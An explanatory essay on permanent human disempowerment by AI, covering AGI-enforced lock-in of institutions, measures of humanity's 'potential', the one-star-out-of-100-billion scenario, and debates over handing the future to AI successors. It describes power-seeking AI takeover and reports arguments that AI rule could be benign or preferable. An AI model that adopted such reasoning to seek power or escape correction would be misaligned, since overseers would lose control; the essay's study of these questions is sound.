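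Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. A defender has a whole star's energy nearby, while an attacker has to bring everything across light years. But a one-kilogram object travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, and a planet can't move out of its way. If attackers had the advantage, settlers couldn't rely on keeping what they had claimed, though people without weapons would hardly benefit from that.

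### Institutions that could last almost for ever

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could make extremely durable institutions technically possible. Governments have always had to rely on officials who die and on successors who understand the founders' aims differently, and AGI could remove both problems.

In MacAskill's summary of how this could work, a dominant country first builds an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. The country then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI where the text is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the country can reload the original AGI to check that their goals haven't changed.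 MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Copying an AGI's goals would be the easiest part of preserving them, because they would be stored as numbers. Suppose an AGI takes up 10 trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a program compares all the copies and resets every bit to the value that most of them have. If the copies fail independently, very few are needed to preserve the original.

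| Copies | Errors that survive the yearly check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 30 a year |
| 5 | one in 10,000 years |
| 7 | one in about 3 billion years |

An AGI that is preserved exactly might still misapply the constitution. If someone reloaded the original after a thousand years, it would know nothing about the world it was judging and would have to rely on newer systems to describe that world. Those systems could mislead it, or people might disagree about what the constitution implied for something its writers had never imagined. The plan also needs an AGI that reliably has the intended goal from the start.

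Institutions wouldn't have to be this durable from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten steps they would have been in power for about 10,000 years, and after 20 for about 10 million. If each step had a 95% chance of success, they would have a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 36% chance of lasting 10 million.

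MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks much of the long-term future could be settled soon. He expects the variance in the future's value, roughly how much better or worse some possible outcomes are than others, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that drop to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as a global concentration of power.

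His main examples involve somebody who wants to fix the future in place, so they fit a dictatorship better than a gradual loss of influence that nobody planned. But he also thinks individual countries could set up such institutions, or two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. People might do this for ordinary reasons, such as preventing a war, and later find that they had also made permanent an arrangement that gave them no say.

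### Could a settled order come undone?

There are plenty of historical reasons to doubt that anything lasts for ever. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Complex systems also tend to drift in ways that their designers didn't foresee, and a civilisation of competing AI systems would be extremely complex.

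MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in a slot. Many past upheavals came from new inventions, natural disasters and foreign conquest. Inventions would eventually run out, advanced technology could manage most disasters, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. This explains well how change could stop, but each part depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

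Human disempowerment could be permanent even if no particular government lasted, as long as each successor also had no need to share power with people. When the Roman Empire collapsed in the west, other people took power, and horses had no more say than before. AI-run empires could likewise rise and fall for a million years without any of them giving people a say.

Rivalry could still help people if one side wanted their support. A commenter on GideonF's post thought it a bit too likely that competition would make human vetoes too great a disadvantage to keep, but hoped the winning AI system might give people back some power. A natural disaster could help only if it damaged AI-run institutions more than it damaged the people who relied on them. A solar storm that destroyed the world's power grids would stop the water pumps as well as the machines, and the survivors might regain control of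 a much poorer world.

People could also use the same technology to protect themselves. If an AGI can enforce a constitution for a million years, the constitution could guarantee people a veto, a share of the stars, or a right to take back any decision they had delegated. It could require people to run each region's essential services without AI for one month every few years, which would preserve their skills and test whether the off switch still worked. An enforced treaty could also solve the problem of the two firms by preventing either from leaving its AI in charge while the other took back control. Such a treaty would need reliable inspection, which MacAskill expects to become possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

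People would have to win these guarantees while they still had enough influence to insist on them.

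## Whether a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost its future

Suppose people never regain their influence but remain comfortable. For billions of years they have good homes, good health and absorbing hobbies, while AI systems decide what gets built, what the law is and what happens to the rest of the galaxy. Humanity isn't extinct, so this future is an existential catastrophe only if people have permanently lost most of their potential.

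A powerless humanity might be perfectly content. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia reports that Ord allows for dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, so contentment doesn't settle whether humanity has lost its future.

In Bales's terms, these people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, because they can still build good lives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites him for the view that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. In the 2024 version of his paper, though, Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be. He allows that some might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a democracy losing it.

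### What "potential" could mean

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), breaks the case for worrying about AI takeover into six premises. The last is that it would be an existential catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently lost power without intending to. Carlsmith gives this a 95% probability if the other five are true. But those five describe AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, so his estimate doesn't automatically apply to obedient systems that keep everyone comfortable.

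Carlsmith notes in a footnote that Ord deliberately leaves "potential" loosely defined. Ord says it depends on the set of futures open to humanity, but doesn't say how. One option he mentions is to measure potential by the best future still open. Another is to use the probability-weighted average value of the future, assuming humanity follows the best possible policy.

Carlsmith questions what it means for a future to be "open". A wonderful future is open to a totalitarian regime in the sense that the regime could choose it, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window although he isn't going to. If potential means the best future that anyone could choose, people lose none of their potential when AI systems take charge, since those systems could still choose a wonderful future.

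One could instead measure humanity's potential by the expected value of its future. Bad news alone could then count as a catastrophe. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value would drop even though nothing had happened to anyone. To judge whether losing control to AI had lowered that value, one would also need to know how well people would have done if they had stayed in charge.

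The table compares these measures using invented values, with extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 100. People live in comfort in both futures run by AI.

| Measure of potential | People in charge | AI in charge, and little else of value exists | AI in charge, and AI systems flourish too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future that whoever is in charge could choose | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value if people follow their best policy | 60 | 1 | 28 |
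| Expected value given what people will probably do | 30 | 1 | 28 |

If AI systems create little of value, the loss of expected value is enormous, whether it is measured against what people could have achieved or what they would probably have achieved. If the AI systems flourish, the loss is still more than half by the first measure but hardly anything by the second. Someone who expects people to manage the future badly therefore has less reason to mind losing control of it.

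Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this. He roughly defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways civilisation could "realistically" develop. That rules out the first measure, because a future that AI systems could choose but almost certainly won't isn't realistic.

The definition also depends on who counts as humanity. Ord, like Bostrom, doesn't limit humanity to the human species, so a thriving AI civilisation could fulfil humanity's potential even if humans had no part in running it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post, predicts that powerless people will probably survive on a tiny share of the universe's resources. It uses a stricter test, counting sufficiently alien AI systems as part of "the future of humanity" only if people, or minds descended from theirs, have understood those systems and on reflection endorsed them as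 a good part of that future.

### One star out of 100 billion

The Milky Way has some 100 billion stars. Suppose humanity keeps the Sun and its planets for good, and AI systems take everything else.

The Sun's output is more than enough for the people alive now. If 8.2 billion people shared all of it, each would have over 2,000 times as much energy as the entire world uses today. A second star would hardly improve their lives. Someone who cares only about present people may regret that they are powerless, but has little reason to regret that they can't use other stars.

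Someone who cares about everyone who could ever live will judge this outcome very differently. Suppose each star could support 100 billion people at a time. With only one star, humanity has 10<sup>11</sup> people, when it could have had 10<sup>22</sup> across the galaxy. The table shows how much of the galaxy's possible value is left, assuming that what the AI systems do elsewhere has no value.

| What matters | Value left, as a share of what was possible |
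|---|---|
| How well people alive today live | Nearly 100% |
| Population, with each tenfold increase adding the same value | 50% |
| Total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives | 0.000000001% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the same point about scale in *No Easy Eutopia*, writing that a future in which life flourishes across a galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one confined to the solar system. They use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain.

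That definition makes the last row demanding. If value grows in proportion to population, a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the galaxy with happy people, and extinction otherwise, would be 100 times as good as a guaranteed solar system of happy people. Hardly anyone would take that gamble. This could mean that value doesn't grow in proportion to population, or that people can't imagine numbers this large well enough to trust their instincts. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral theory on which a nearly ideal future is easy to reach.

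A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible can still be good. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one contributor warns against imagining such a future as barren or hollow, because even today's world with its suffering removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best that people could achieve.

Humanity might also get more than one star. Beren, who argued that owning capital wouldn't prevent disempowerment, is more cheerful about the result in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025). He calculates that even a billionth of the stars that civilisation could reach would be hundreds of galaxies, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance. But he counts all 200 billion to a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, many of which are too far away to reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses an estimate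 of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, a billionth of which is four, still plenty for trillions of people.

The post nevertheless regards permanent disempowerment as a severe loss. A limited supply of matter and energy would restrict how long a civilisation could last and prevent human minds from ever growing to match the most powerful AI systems. The post proposes waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, before building AI that could claim the rest of the universe. Cosmic expansion puts roughly one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a 1,000-year wait would forfeit only about one five-millionth of them.

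But everyone alive today might die during the wait. A 70-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a strong personal reason to want it soon, even if her descendants end up with one star instead of billions. The two views therefore differ on what to do now, as well as on how to judge the far future.

### Whether powerlessness is a loss in itself

For Kulveit and colleagues, part of the loss is that people can no longer direct resources towards goals they have chosen. This could be bad because people would have used the resources well, in which case the loss is whatever they would have achieved. It could also be bad because governing themselves is valuable in itself, in which case people lose something even if AI systems achieve more.

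Guardianship illustrates the second reason. Suppose a court appoints a guardian to manage a rich woman's affairs. He doubles her investments and finds her a nicer flat than any she would have picked. If she is capable of managing her own affairs, most people would still think he had wronged her.

Bales discusses a similar idea in political philosophy. On some accounts, someone dominates another person if he is able to control her illegitimately, even if he never does so. People would then be dominated even by AI rulers who always treated them kindly. But Bales also notes that having power over people doesn't always mean dominating them. A basketball coach doesn't disempower the players by telling them when to train and where to play, because he does so with their consent and for their benefit.

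*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* argues, much as Manheim does, that people can't lose control they never had, but adds that they hardly miss it. If an ordinary worker quits, someone much like her will take the job, and nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones. Yet most people are reasonably happy, because they find meaning in their families, work and hobbies. Beren asks why such a person should care whether the officials who ignore her are humans or machines, and suggests that machines might even govern her better.

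This is a good argument against the idea that powerless people must be miserable, but a weaker one for the idea that they have lost nothing, because voters who are powerless alone can still remove a government together. Beren accepts that disempowerment is very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but doubts that this viewpoint matters much to individuals. It clearly matters to some of them. A woman who wants her language to survive, or factory farming to end, needs a society that people like her can change, however comfortable she is.

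He also observes that human values have changed dramatically over the centuries and that nobody has been able to pass theirs on reliably. If values have always changed this way, humanity never had much control over its long-term future. But people have been able to correct some of their mistakes, as when they abolished slavery, and a powerless humanity could do that only if the AI systems agreed.

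### Whether aligned AI systems would choose better

Human control does not guarantee a good future. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) notes that a future shaped by human values could be worse than one shaped by competition, depending on whose values prevail. AI systems that understood people's interests and sincerely cared about them might prevent wars and cure diseases that human governments wouldn't. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia.

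Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument gives both sides reason to worry. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live freely and happily at any one time, with no wars and hardly any animal suffering. Even this world could miss out on most of the possible value. Its inhabitants might, for example, mistreat digital minds without realising it, or ban some activity that would have made life far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many factors, so that one serious flaw can ruin the whole. With ten factors, a civilisation that got each one 80% right would achieve only 11% of the possible value.

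On one view, a civilisation that reached a nearly ideal future would probably have aimed at it deliberately. AI-run firms that grow because growth is profitable aren't aiming at such a future, so they would almost certainly miss it, even if they left people in comfort. People might miss it too. Keeping them in charge improves the odds only if they would try to find out what a good future requires, or would build AI systems that tried on their behalf.

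### What the AI systems' own lives are worth

If total wellbeing is what matters, 100 billion comfortable people count for very little compared with what happens around the other 100 billion stars. Almost nothing has been lost if AI systems there lead lives as good as human ones, but almost everything has been lost if they have no experiences at all. If they suffer, the future could be worse than extinction. A 10% chance that they flourish, with nothing of value otherwise, would be worth as much in expectation as ten billion solar systems like the human one. The number of other stars is why the loss looks so large, but it also means that the size of the loss depends almost entirely on AI minds that nobody yet understands.

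Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism about what such systems would do. They might be conscious and happy by default, or share some human values because people trained them. All highly intelligent minds might also converge on the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He thinks this last reason is bad, because if engineers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to fight poverty instead. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but thinks people would be unwise to rely on this if AI were much more powerful than they were.

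Hendrycks makes a similar objection to trusting smarter AI to be more moral. That trust assumes that true moral claims exist, that reason can discover them, and that AI systems that acted on them would be good for humans. He thinks any of these could be true, but that staking humanity's future on all of them would be "folly". Supporters of AI successors can drop the last assumption, since they may think a future good even if humans gain nothing from it. But they must instead assume that the AI systems would act on whatever moral truths they discovered.

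Some people already favour a handover. Chin and colleagues distinguish advocates who want AI to succeed humanity without any cruelty to humans from more extreme groups, such as Way of the Future, a proposed religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. A humane advocate could regard the one-star future as close to ideal, since the humans are comfortable and their successors have the galaxy. Others think human values are distinctively important. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on this view, just giving digital beings the vote could lose almost everything worthwhile, because they would soon outnumber people.

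### Keeping the choice open

Duvenaud thinks people don't need to settle these disagreements yet. He told Wiblin that if something like existing humans remain in charge, they can decide later what to do with the universe. They can hand most of it over to AI successors if they come to believe the successors deserve it, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve if they prefer, but they can't choose either once they have lost control.

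Suppose that handing the galaxy over to AI systems would have a value of 100 or 0, with equal probability, and that keeping it would have a value of 60. Handing it over now has an expected value of 50, so people who have to decide immediately should keep it. But if they wait until they know which value is correct, they get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. The benefit of waiting depends on how well they judge. If they choose correctly 80% of the time, the average is 70. If they choose correctly less than 60% of the time, they would do better never to hand it over.

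Wiblin objected that something might be valuable whether or not anyone believes it is. In that case, machines could take control, pursue what is truly valuable, and produce a good future that no human had endorsed. He added that if AI systems are conscious, satisfying their preferences may matter too, which would make transferring resources to them less worrying.

Duvenaud replied that what is good ultimately depends on what is in people's heads. He added that it would be a "really weird corner case" if humanity died and its desires were fulfilled anyway, because if people had died, something else had probably gone horribly wrong. This second argument is weaker if people are alive and comfortable. AI systems that look after people for billions of years evidently care about them, or at least respect some agreement with them, so it would be less surprising if those systems also did other things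 people would endorse.

Human control can also close off options. People might destroy themselves in a war, or one faction might use its control to permanently impose its own vision. Humanity might also refuse to share the galaxy, however strong the case for sharing became, simply because people wanted it for themselves. And if AI systems can suffer, they could be harmed while people delay a decision about sharing power. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AI systems might have just claims to political rights and autonomy, and denies that humans have a deep right to power over them. He still wants people to keep control until they understand these questions well enough to choose wisely.

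### Choosing a handover and drifting into one

Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be the right path, provided that people take it "on purpose, with full knowledge" of what they are doing. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes ceding the future to worthy descendants from an accidental handover that few people would endorse. Mowshowitz thinks any such succession would be very hard to get right, and that the chances look especially bad if people lose control unintentionally.

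To choose a handover to AI, people would need to consider the overall result and have a realistic alternative. Choosing each step isn't enough, since people could also drift into powerlessness that way. A country that hands its decisions to AI only because its rivals would otherwise crush it has agreed under duress, much like someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint.

People who transferred power to AI would also be much safer if they could take it back. The United Kingdom joined the European Communities in 1973, transferring some of its lawmaking powers, and voters approved its membership two years later. In 2016 they voted to leave what had become the European Union, and the country left in 2020. Leaving was slow and contentious, but it was possible because Britain still had its own parliament, courts and civil service. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a transfer to AI that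 people could reverse wouldn't be permanent disempowerment, even if nobody reversed it.

A choice that nobody can reverse is harder to judge. If 90% of adults voted to give AI systems permanent authority, the other 10% would lose their influence against their will, and so would everyone born later. The systems that stood to gain might also have helped shape the voters' opinions. Defenders of the vote could answer that every generation makes some irreversible decisions for the next, and that refusing a good offer might also be irreversible if it never came again.

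If people drift into permanent powerlessness and the AI systems happen to use the galaxy well, whether humanity has lost its future depends on why it matters that people choose their future. Someone who cares only about results can call the outcome a lucky escape. She would prefer a deliberate handover mainly because people could test the systems first, perhaps by letting them govern one region for a generation. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will think people have lost something important even in this case. She may still hesitate to call the loss a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, since billions of people are alive and living well.
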